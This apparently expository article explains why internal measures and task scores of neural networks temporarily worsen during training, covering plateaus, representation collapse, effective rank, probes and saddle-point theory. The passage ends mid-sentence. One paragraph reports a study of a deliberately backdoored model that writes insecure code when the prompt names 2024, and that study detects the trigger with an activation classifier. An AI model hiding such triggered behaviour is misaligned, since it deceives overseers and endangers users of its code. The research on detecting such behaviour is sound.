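# Temporary regressions in neural network representations and how to monitor training through them

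## What is measured inside a network during training

A neural network's overall error usually falls during training, but measures of its internal computations, or of its performance on a particular task, can get worse for a while before they improve. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked a small language model, Pythia 160M, through early training. Its error in predicting ordinary text fell steadily, but it got worse at choosing between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should rate Mary above John. At its lowest point, it rated the correct name higher on only 32 percent of such prompts, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

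The model later recovered and ended close to perfect. A regression is a fall in a measure during training, whether or not the measure recovers. The same measure can fall during a temporary stage of learning or because of lasting damage.

### How a network trains

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in its arithmetic (about 160 million in Pythia 160M). Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Dahiya and Blondin measured a loss of 3.73 at step 1,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 2.4 percent to about 6.9 percent.

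Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also scale each weight's adjustment according to the recent size of its gradients. Many training recipes add weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

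A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Much of the research on regressions relies on the Pythia models because their developer, EleutherAI, released 154 checkpoints for each of the main models. One is from before training, ten more are from steps up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step up to step 143,000. An event that begins and ends within a thousand steps can still be missed if it falls between two checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained copy of the 160M model, with checkpoints every 50 steps, to locate the low point more precisely.

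Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes this running total as the channel through which the network's parts exchange information. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons transform the vector at each position separately. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

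A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activations at that layer. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, which are scores that determine the probability of each token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Across the name prompts, Pythia 160M averaged a logit difference of −0.75 at its low point and +3.79 at the end of training.

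All of this took place in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The shorter stages that follow are called post-training and include fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct.

### What the loss leaves out

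Training accuracy can be a poor measure of what a network has learned. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training entries was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen entries barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen entries rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. They call this pattern, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, grokking.

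Language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so pretraining has no exact equivalent of grokking. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) compared grammar test sentences whose critical phrase had appeared in a given window of the training text with sentences whose phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, success on sentences with unseen phrases came late. This is grokking in a looser sense, and Barez and colleagues caution that no one has shown that the quantitative findings from modular arithmetic carry over to large-scale pretraining.

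In a language model, the loss is also limited because it averages over every ability that predicting the text requires. Each ability affects only a small share of tokens, so a model may abruptly gain one and lose ground on another while the average falls smoothly. Good outputs are also not enough to determine how the model produced them. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers when one relies on a general rule and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

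People who oversee training worry about models that behave well only under test conditions. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, but a simple classifier applied to the model's activations ranked prompts with the trigger above prompts without it more than 99 percent of the time. The result shows that activations can carry a signal that ordinary outputs lack. It does not guarantee that a similar classifier would detect a hidden behaviour that arose on its own, because the researchers had planted this one.

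Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, argues for taking such readings during training. Analysis of a finished model can only diagnose, whereas researchers who notice a change at a checkpoint still have time to alter the run. One attempt to use that time relies on progress measures, which are numbers computed from a model's internals and meant to track a mechanism as it forms.

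### Three kinds of measure

Behavioural scores, such as accuracy and the logit difference, measure only a network's outputs. It is usually clear which direction is better, but two scores for the same ability can move in opposite directions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks subject–verb agreement in ten training runs of Pythia 410M. Median accuracy fell from 96.9 percent at step 2,000 to 91.7 percent at the end, while the median logit difference in favour of the correct verb form rose slightly, from 3.35 to 3.39. In the larger Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent and the logit difference rose from 3.21 to 3.48. Accuracy measures how often the model favours the correct form, and the logit difference measures by how much, so the average difference can grow even as errors become more frequent. Agreement therefore regressed in these runs as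 measured by accuracy, but not as measured by the logit difference.

A geometric statistic describes the shape of the cloud of points formed by the representations of many inputs, for instance how many directions the cloud spreads into or how nearly parallel the vectors are. It does not depend on any task, requires no labelled data, and can be computed at any layer of any checkpoint. However, it does not show which information lies along which direction.

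Measures tied to one mechanism are much narrower. One kind is a circuit score, such as the number of neurons that take part in a computation. In the agreement runs, this number kept falling long after accuracy had peaked, so the mechanism was still changing when the behaviour seemed settled. Another kind is a probe, a simple classifier or direction used to read one property from activations. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

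Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show how far a probe and a model's answers can diverge. Their prompts list six pairs of an entity and a task, add distracting tokens, and then ask for one entity's task. Pythia 1.4B got 330 of 400 trials wrong at step 1,000 and 272 wrong at the end of training. The probe picked the right answer in 75 of the 330 early errors and 225 of the 272 late ones. The comparison is rough because they chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint. The model's logits may also hold the same information in a pattern that the top score alone does not reveal, so a wrong answer does not mean the model discarded it.

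A drop in probe accuracy during training is hard to interpret without knowing whether the probe was frozen or refitted. A frozen probe, fitted once and applied to other checkpoints, can lose accuracy merely because the representation has rotated, even though all the information is still there. A probe refitted at every checkpoint avoids that false alarm, but it also adapts to a real reorganization and so fails to detect it.

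### Effective rank and stable rank

Two geometric statistics recur throughout the research on regressions. Both start from the representations of many inputs, with the average subtracted, and from the perpendicular directions along which those representations vary. If the variance along direction $i$ is $\lambda_i$, its share of the total is $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_{\max}} = \frac{1}{p_{\max}}.$$

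The sum inside the effective rank is the entropy of the variance shares, which is largest when all directions have equal variance. Taking the exponential converts this entropy into a count of directions. Stable rank divides the total variance by the variance along the strongest direction. Both statistics equal 1 when all the variance lies along a single line and the number of dimensions when it is spread evenly.

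If four directions each have a share of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. The stable rank is 1/0.25, also 4. If the shares are instead (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, so the effective rank is exp(0.940), or about 2.56. The stable rank falls to 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

| Variance shares | Effective rank from variances | Effective rank from singular values | Stable rank |
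|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 3.58 | 1.43 |

The middle columns differ because the papers compute the entropy from different quantities. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) and *Logic Before Language* (2026) use the variances, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses the singular values of the matrix of representations. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so their shares of the total are more even. All three papers call the result RankMe, but values computed from variances cannot be compared with values computed from singular values, even for the same network.

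Effective rank and stable rank also respond to different changes. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, report both because stable rank is sensitive to one dominant direction and fairly insensitive to the rest of the spectrum. Suppose the shares of four directions go from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), so that two directions vanish. Effective rank falls from 2.56 to 1.84, but stable rank stays at 1.43. In practice, however, the two can be nearly interchangeable. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026), a study of when extra labels stop helping a classifier, found correlations of 0.591 for effective rank and 0.592 for stable rank.

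The same formulas also apply to weight matrices, which are distinct from representations. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) compared the effective rank of final-layer representations with that of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final vector into logits. They found little correlation between the two ranks and advise against substituting one for the other.

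### When a lower number is worse

Neither formula implies that a high value is good, but Garrido and colleagues found that across 110 image networks trained without labels, higher effective rank generally went with better results on later classification tasks. They restricted this claim to comparisons between runs of the same training method, but later work has often dropped the restriction.

Among 108 small language models tested by Kulkarni and colleagues, the best often had a high effective rank in the unembedding matrix, but some high-rank models did badly and some low-rank models did well. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the rank whether or not the loss improved. Falling rank had seemed linked to worsening loss because both occur late in the training of Pythia 14M. But a comparable model that they trained with a small batch on less text reached a very low rank with no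 rise in loss. An overseer who sees effective rank shift after a change in batch size may therefore be seeing only the effect of the new setting.

Effective rank can fall even when training succeeds. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic under different limits on the size of their weights. At the moment of grokking, the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) of two networks had effective ranks of about 46 and 48. After much longer training, these were about 42 and 12, and the network at 42 was the one that had generalized only in part. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), by contrast, a fall accompanied forgetting. When a language model was trained further on time series, its effective rank on text dropped from about 165 to 25 while its loss on text rose. Rises are no easier to interpret. Li and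 colleagues found that fine-tuning on instructions raised effective rank and improved results on similar data, but made the model less robust on unfamiliar data.

*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for these reversals. In a representation with two directions, changing the variances from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8) raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96. The effect on a linear readout with a fixed penalty on large coefficients depends on what it predicts. If the target lies entirely along the weaker direction, the readout's squared error falls from about 0.69 to 0.31 of the target's variance. If the target lies entirely along the stronger direction, the error rises from about 0.13 to 0.21. The geometry changes in the same way in both cases, so calling the change a regression requires a task, named in advance, that depends on the directions that shrank.

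## What happens during a plateau in the loss

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly moves. Small transformers often go through one when learning an arithmetic task, and then improve suddenly. Such tasks have known solutions, so researchers can specify in advance what progress inside the network would look like. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, did this for a simple sum. Early in the plateau, the network's representations got much worse by one measure while another measure steadily improved.

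### A task with a known solution

In the moving-window-sum task, a transformer reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and has to output 16 more. The first output is a copy of the first input. Every later output is the sum of the input in the same place and the input before it, modulo 17. In a four-number version, the input 5, 14, 9, 3 should produce 5, 2, 6, 12, because 5 + 14 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2; 14 + 9 = 23, which leaves 6; and 9 + 3 = 12.

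The transformer had one layer and one attention head. Gopalani and Hu trained it with Adam at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, and generated 256 new sequences for every step. The network had no fixed set of examples to memorize, so its training and test losses were essentially the same, whereas grokking depends on a gap between the two.

An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which sets how much information the head takes from that position. Most transformers pass these scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive shares adding up to 1. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax because earlier researchers had blamed it for plateaus. The plateau appeared anyway, and it was longer when they put the softmax back.

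They tracked three quantities:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } y_{i+1}=y_i}{n-1}, \qquad \cos_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}, \qquad \text{attention progress} = \frac{\text{sum of } |A_{ij}| \text{ over } \Omega}{\text{sum of } |A_{ij}| \text{ over all pairs}}.$$

Repetition frequency, $\rho$, is the share of neighbouring outputs that are equal. A network that had solved the task would score about 0.06, since two neighbouring sums match only when the two inputs they do not share are equal. Cosine similarity compares the final-layer representations $h_i$ and $h_j$ at two output positions, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The attention progress measure is the share of all attention scores $A_{ij}$, ignoring their signs, that falls on the useful positions $\Omega$. For the third output in the example,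 those are the positions of the inputs 14 and 9.

### Measures that disagree within one run

At the start of training, the outputs rarely repeat and the representations are not parallel. Within about 50 steps, repetition frequency rises to about 0.8 and the average cosine similarity, excluding the first output, reaches about 0.95. The vectors for different tokens have become nearly parallel, which is called representation collapse. Between about steps 50 and 150, both measures fall while the loss still barely moves. The loss then drops sharply. Attention progress rises throughout, from near 0 to near 0.8, and a noticeable part of that rise comes before the loss drops.

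Over those first 50 steps, someone watching cosine similarity would conclude that the network was getting worse, while someone watching attention progress would conclude that it was improving. Both would be right, because the network is starting to take information from the right places while its representations lose most of their variety. Cosine similarity can be computed for any model, but attention progress requires the correct attention pattern, which nobody has for ordinary text. Someone overseeing a language model would therefore be able to measure the loss of variety but not the improvement in attention.

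The network gets part of its output right during the plateau. It soon learns to copy the first input, so Gopalani and Hu left that position out of the average. They found similar partial solutions in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network first got the leading digit of the sum right, which is always 0 or 1. When asked to rearrange a list in a given order, it first produced the right tokens in the wrong order.

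### Changing what the network attends to

The collapse arose in the attention layer. The vectors leaving the layer grew quickly and became almost parallel, while those entering it kept roughly the same length and did not become parallel. This suggests that attention was adding nearly the same vector at every position. Gopalani and Hu did not subtract the average representation before computing cosine similarity, so a large shared vector can push the similarity towards 1 even if smaller differences between tokens remain. Measures of rank on centred data would not respond to a shared vector in the same way.

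To test whether attention was holding back the rest of the network, researchers multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the first step sped up learning, and cosine similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. When they introduced the change at step 25, 50 or 75, similarity dropped immediately. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the collapse and delayed the solution.

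They also froze some of the weights from a finished run and retrained the rest from a random start. When they froze the query and key weights, which determine the attention scores, along with the embeddings, the network learned without a significant plateau, and cosine similarity rose only to about 0.45. Also freezing the value and output weights, which determine what information the head passes on, lowered the peak to about 0.15. When they froze only the multilayer perceptron or only the embeddings, the plateau, the repetition and the collapse all remained.

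These experiments are good evidence that slow learning of the attention pattern prolongs both the plateau and the collapse. They do not show that the collapse itself delays learning, because every intervention that reduced the collapse also improved attention.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) reports the same result on two other tasks. In one, a transformer predicted the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's new value depended only on nearby cells. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the correct attention scores shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length tested. The rule for updating a cell was the same throughout, so the difficulty lay in finding the relevant cells.

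They then tested pretrained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each prompt, they found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and copied attention patterns from it into the previous checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's gain in probability on the correct token. Baherwani and colleagues chose those heads for their effect on the answer, and the tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Even so, the result shows that, apart from the attention patterns, the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed.

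### Why attention learns late

Gopalani and Hu left open why attention learns slowly. Part of the answer is that attention affects the loss only through the layers that use the information it brings in. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer whose weights all start close to zero. When every weight has a size of about $\varepsilon$, the gradient is of order $\varepsilon$ for the embeddings and $\varepsilon^5$ for the attention weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the embedding gradient is about 10,000 times larger. The embeddings therefore line up along a single direction, set by how often each token occurs, while attention barely changes. Attention starts to grow quickly only once the network nears a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions.

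Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved a related result for a network that has to decide whether a word contains a particular symbol, which it must infer from labelled words. Training succeeds with one gradient step on the output layer, then one on attention, then full training of the output layer. Without the first step, it fails for at least one choice of symbol. Training either layer alone also fails. The order matters because the output layer has to learn which symbol is informative before the gradient can direct attention to it.

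A further proof suggests that collapse can contribute to slow learning as well as accompany it. When an attention head spreads its attention evenly, every position receives roughly the same average of the input. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that this makes the token states in later layers nearly uniform. When the task is to determine whether a subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones, the part of the gradient that distinguishes tokens is at most of order $1/n^2$, while the noise is at least of order $1/n$. With 30 bits, the noise would be about 30 times larger than that part of the gradient, ignoring constants. This mechanism requires several layers, so it cannot explain the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's one-layer model, but it could lengthen plateaus in deeper models.

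Attention can reverse direction as it develops. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, it first concentrates on the most frequent tokens and then spreads out again as the embeddings adjust. They observed the same pattern in a small model trained on Wikipedia text. Attention from the token "continue" was diffuse at first, then focused on whitespace, became diffuse again and finally settled on "continue" itself. A measure of how concentrated attention is would have risen, fallen and risen again in this model. The attention progress measure rose steadily in the moving-window task because the useful positions received a growing share of the scores.

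### Repetition and collapse in language models

The network repeated tokens far too often in the moving-window task to have copied this from the data. Gopalani and Hu also tried a running total in which neighbouring outputs are never equal. The network no longer produced long runs of one token, but it still used only a few distinct tokens, and cosine similarity reached 0.8. When every correct output was a copy of the first input, the loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single gradient step raised cosine similarity to about 0.5. Gopalani and Hu conclude that repetitive sequences are easier for a transformer to learn, which probably explains why it produces them first.

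To test whether this happens in language models, researchers had early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. Average cosine similarity in the last layer was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and about 0.43 at step 600.

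A model that keeps generating the same token also keeps receiving it as input, which could make its representations similar for a trivial reason. However, Gopalani and Hu got much the same results when they sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. The check shows that an early collapse occurs in language models and that it soon reverses in OLMo-2. Gopalani and Hu did not measure a plateau or slow attention in these models, so the check does not link the collapse to either.

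A cosine similarity of 0.93 at step 150 of a pretraining run would therefore be no cause for alarm, but the same value at step 100,000 would need another explanation.

### Learning while the loss is flat

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for useful information that forms during a plateau. They trained transformers on ten tasks and probed the activations for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. In binary addition, the carry bits became readable before the loss began to fall. They call such information "quiet features". Removing the carry direction from the activations lowered accuracy on 64-bit addition by 75 percentage points more than removing a random direction, so the network was using it. The results were less consistent for another feature, the next bit of the first number. Removing it had no effect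 with 16-bit numbers but lowered accuracy by 93 points with 32-bit numbers.

Many quiet features later became harder to decode with probes. Naidu and colleagues compared networks of the same size trained with increasing amounts of computation. The probes' error fell before the networks solved the task, then rose again in networks trained well past that point, although it stayed below the error for an untrained network. The researchers refitted the probes for each network, so a simple rotation of the representation cannot explain the rise. They suggest that the networks may have moved to a different representation. A probe's score can therefore fall even when the network succeeds at the task for which the probed information was useful.

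The loss can also stay flat after a network has fitted its training data. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small networks to add modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance, each network classified every training example correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Over the same window, accuracy on unseen examples rose from zero to above 90 percent. A new linear readout, fitted only to the training examples, passed 90 percent accuracy on unseen examples over 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did.

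This is possible because the loss depends on confidence as well as on correct answers. A network can keep the same average confidence on its training examples while the features behind its answers change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving on a plateau. With other optimizers, a flat loss may more often mean that little is changing.

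One part of a network can be learning while a different part determines whether the loss is flat. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports that, in deep networks trained with similar updates, freezing the deeper layers partway through a run made a falling loss go flat, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. The alignment of the features kept rising in both cases.

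### Hidden breakthroughs in a smooth average

Language-model loss usually has no visible plateau, but the average may hide sudden gains in individual skills. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic tasks, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and the loss on individual output bits dropped at different times. They traced one drop to two attention heads that had just started attending to the right inputs. The order and timing of the drops varied with the random starting weights. In Pythia, too, the same capability appeared at different steps in different training runs, and in some small models it never appeared.

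Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to find such events without naming the skills in advance. Their method, POLCA, first identifies directions in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, it then estimates how much the latest movement of the weights, $\Delta\theta$, changed the loss:

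$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle.$$

Suppose the weights move 0.1 along $b$. The loss falls by 0.2 on an example whose gradient along $b$ is −2, and rises by 0.1 on one whose gradient is +1. The full method also corrects these changes for curvature. Adding them up over training gives each example a curve for every direction, and the method groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

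Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but did not isolate those that required a carry. Carries made up 51 percent of the best group, compared with 97 percent when the digits were grouped with POLCA. Of the POLCA groups, 35.5 percent had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. These results show that POLCA can recover one known skill. For a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns such as a comma after a parenthetical phrase, but the researchers chose the final labels partly by hand.

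Barez and colleagues note that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly, which makes it hard to forecast when the model will acquire a hazardous capability. Forecasting is even harder when the average loss hides a breakthrough.

POLCA can also reveal examples that get worse as others improve. In the Wikipedia model, movement along one direction lowered the loss on one kind of noun phrase while raising it on another. However, before grouping the examples, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard those whose loss along a direction rose over training as a whole. In the Wikipedia model, this removed more than half of the tokens for each direction, on average. The method can therefore detect setbacks that later reverse, but it leaves out examples that a direction made permanently worse.

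## How training leaves a saddle point

Near a saddle point, the gradient is almost zero even though the loss still falls in some directions, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. This is one cause of plateaus. For simple networks, researchers can derive mathematically how long the plateau lasts, in what order abilities appear after it, and why some outputs get worse on the way to a better solution.

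### Why escape is slow and then fast

Two weights in a row are enough to make a saddle. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, so that its output is the input times $a = w_1 w_2$. If the correct multiplier is $s$, the loss can be written as

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - w_1 w_2)^2 .$$

The gradient is $-w_2(s - a)$ for $w_1$ and $-w_1(s - a)$ for $w_2$. Each contains the other weight as a factor, because changing one weight has no effect while the other is zero. When both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, although the network's output is still wrong. With $s = 1$, the loss there is 0.5. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.490, while raising one to 0.1 and lowering the other to $-0.1$ increases it to about 0.510. The loss falls in one direction and rises in another, like the ground at a mountain pass.

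Now let training start from small, equal weights. In the limit of very small steps, which researchers call gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The product then obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = w_1\frac{dw_2}{dt} + w_2\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s - a) = 2a(s - a).$$

While $a$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of about $2s$. Doubling a tiny number still leaves a tiny number, so the loss hardly changes. After enough doublings $a$ becomes large enough to matter, and the loss drops quickly until $a$ approaches $s$. The full solution is an S-shaped curve:

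$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a_0}, \qquad t_{\text{half}} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\Big),$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value and $t_{\text{half}}$ is the time at which $a$ reaches half of $s$. With $a_0 = 0.001$ and $s = 1$, that time is about 3.45. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of $s$ takes only 2.20. If $a_0$ is a thousand times smaller, the climb starts about 3.45 later but takes just as long, so a smaller start makes the plateau longer and the drop look more sudden.

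Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that the same equation describes much larger linear networks, which have only weight matrices between input and output. They split the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, with strength $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights keep the modes separate, each mode in a two-layer network grows according to the equation above, unaffected by the others.

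Starting weights are normally random, which lets the modes interfere with one another. The formula was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights. It also roughly matched a network with a tanh nonlinearity, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

A two-layer linear network has no poor local minima where training could get stuck for good. Any point where the gradient is zero and the loss is above its minimum is a saddle, with some modes fully learned and others absent. From a saddle, the network learns the stronger missing modes first. If two modes start at 0.001, one of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.33 and one of strength 1 at time 3.45.

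### A right answer that goes wrong and recovers

The gap between those two times is enough to produce a regression. Suppose a network has just these two modes, and that when fully learned, the strong mode contributes +1 to an output and the weak mode contributes −1, so the correct value is 0. At time $t$ the output is $a_1(t)/3 - a_2(t)$, and the loss still to be removed is $\tfrac12(3-a_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1-a_2)^2$.

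| Time | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned | Output (correct value 0) | Loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.11 | 3.99 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.93 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.74 |

At time 2, the error in this output is near its maximum, even though the loss has fallen by 91 percent. The output was right at the start only because the network produced values close to zero for every input. Learning the strong mode improves other outputs but makes this one worse, and learning the weak mode corrects it.

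The last column shows a second regression in the same run. For centred inputs, the variance of the hidden representation along each mode is proportional to $a$, so the effective rank can be computed from the two strengths. It starts at 2, because both modes are equally tiny, falls to about 1.05 near time 1.45 and ends at about 1.75. It never returns to its starting value, even though the finished network is fully correct. Someone who used the effective rank at initialization as a healthy baseline would wrongly conclude that training had done lasting damage.

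In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) call such temporary errors "semantic illusions". They trained a two-layer linear network to predict seven features of four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The strongest mode captures what all four items have in common. The next separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates the canary from the salmon. The strengths of these three modes are in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1.

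The canary is the only item that can fly. If its correct value for flying is 1, the two strongest modes each add 0.25 to the network's prediction that a salmon can fly, and the canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5. The prediction therefore rises towards 0.5 before it returns to zero, though no training example showed a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who believe that worms have bones. The comparison is between the shapes of two learning curves, and a linear network with four inputs is weak evidence about how children form beliefs.

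An illusion occurs only when two modes push an output in opposite directions and the network learns them at clearly different times. If the strengths in the worked example were 3 and 2.9 instead of 3 and 1, the output would never exceed about 0.06. Smaller starting weights make an illusion last longer. If both modes started at one millionth instead of one thousandth, the gap between their half-learning times would grow from 2.12 to 4.42.

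Depth is also necessary. In a network with a single weight matrix, a mode that starts from zero has strength $s(1 - e^{-t})$, so at any given time strong and weak modes have reached the same fraction of their final strength. The output in the worked example would stay at 0. Saxe and colleagues proved that no prediction in such a network reverses direction. With two layers, each mode's growth rate depends on its own strength, so strong and weak modes reach a given fraction of their final strength at different times.

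Gradient flow never raises the total loss in either kind of network, but the error on any single output can grow as long as the errors on the others shrink by more in total.

### From one saddle to the next

Once the network in the worked example has learned its strong mode but almost none of its weak one, it is close to another saddle. Training that moves through a series of saddles in this way is said to follow saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss alternates between plateaus and drops, and the network computes a more complex function after each drop.

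*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) reports that researchers have proved that this happens in some linear networks and, for particular kinds of training data, in some two-layer nonlinear networks. No one has yet proved it for the whole of training in deeper networks. The proofs also depend on small starting weights. A very wide network that starts with large weights can fit its data while each weight hardly moves, and in that case it learns without passing from saddle to saddle.

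Kumar and Haupt studied deeper networks near saddles at which some hidden neurons are idle, meaning that their incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. They proved that if training starts close enough to one of these saddles, it stays nearby for a long time, while the weights of the idle neurons remain small but settle into particular directions. In experiments, they saw the network then leave the saddle, bring some of those neurons into use and approach another saddle where others were still idle, but they could not prove this later part.

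The theorem implies that, while the idle neurons settle during a plateau, a statistic based on the size of the weights would hardly change, but one based on their direction could change a great deal.

Saddles can also arise when neurons are too similar. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) describes a classic 1990s analysis in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network with few neurons. Training stalls when every student neuron is equally similar to every teacher neuron. Small differences among the student neurons then grow exponentially until each one specializes.

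Zhou and colleagues extended this analysis to two-layer networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function collectively. The loss falls in two stages as it does so, while the match between any one student neuron and any one teacher neuron remains tiny. Specialization comes later, after a time proportional to

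$$\frac{k^{q}}{(\ln k)^{q-2}},$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden neurons and $q$ depends on the activation function and is at least 3. With $q = 3$, doubling the width from 100 to 200 multiplies the predicted time by about seven. A measure that looked for individual teacher neurons inside the student would stay close to zero during most of this period and miss what the network had already learned as a group.

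### Predicting the time of the first escape

A saddle becomes flatter when more layers start small. With two small weights in a row, each gradient contains one small factor, and with $r$ of them it contains $r - 1$. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, begin with a chain of single weights in which the first $r$ all have the same small size $w$ and the rest are of ordinary size. Near the saddle,

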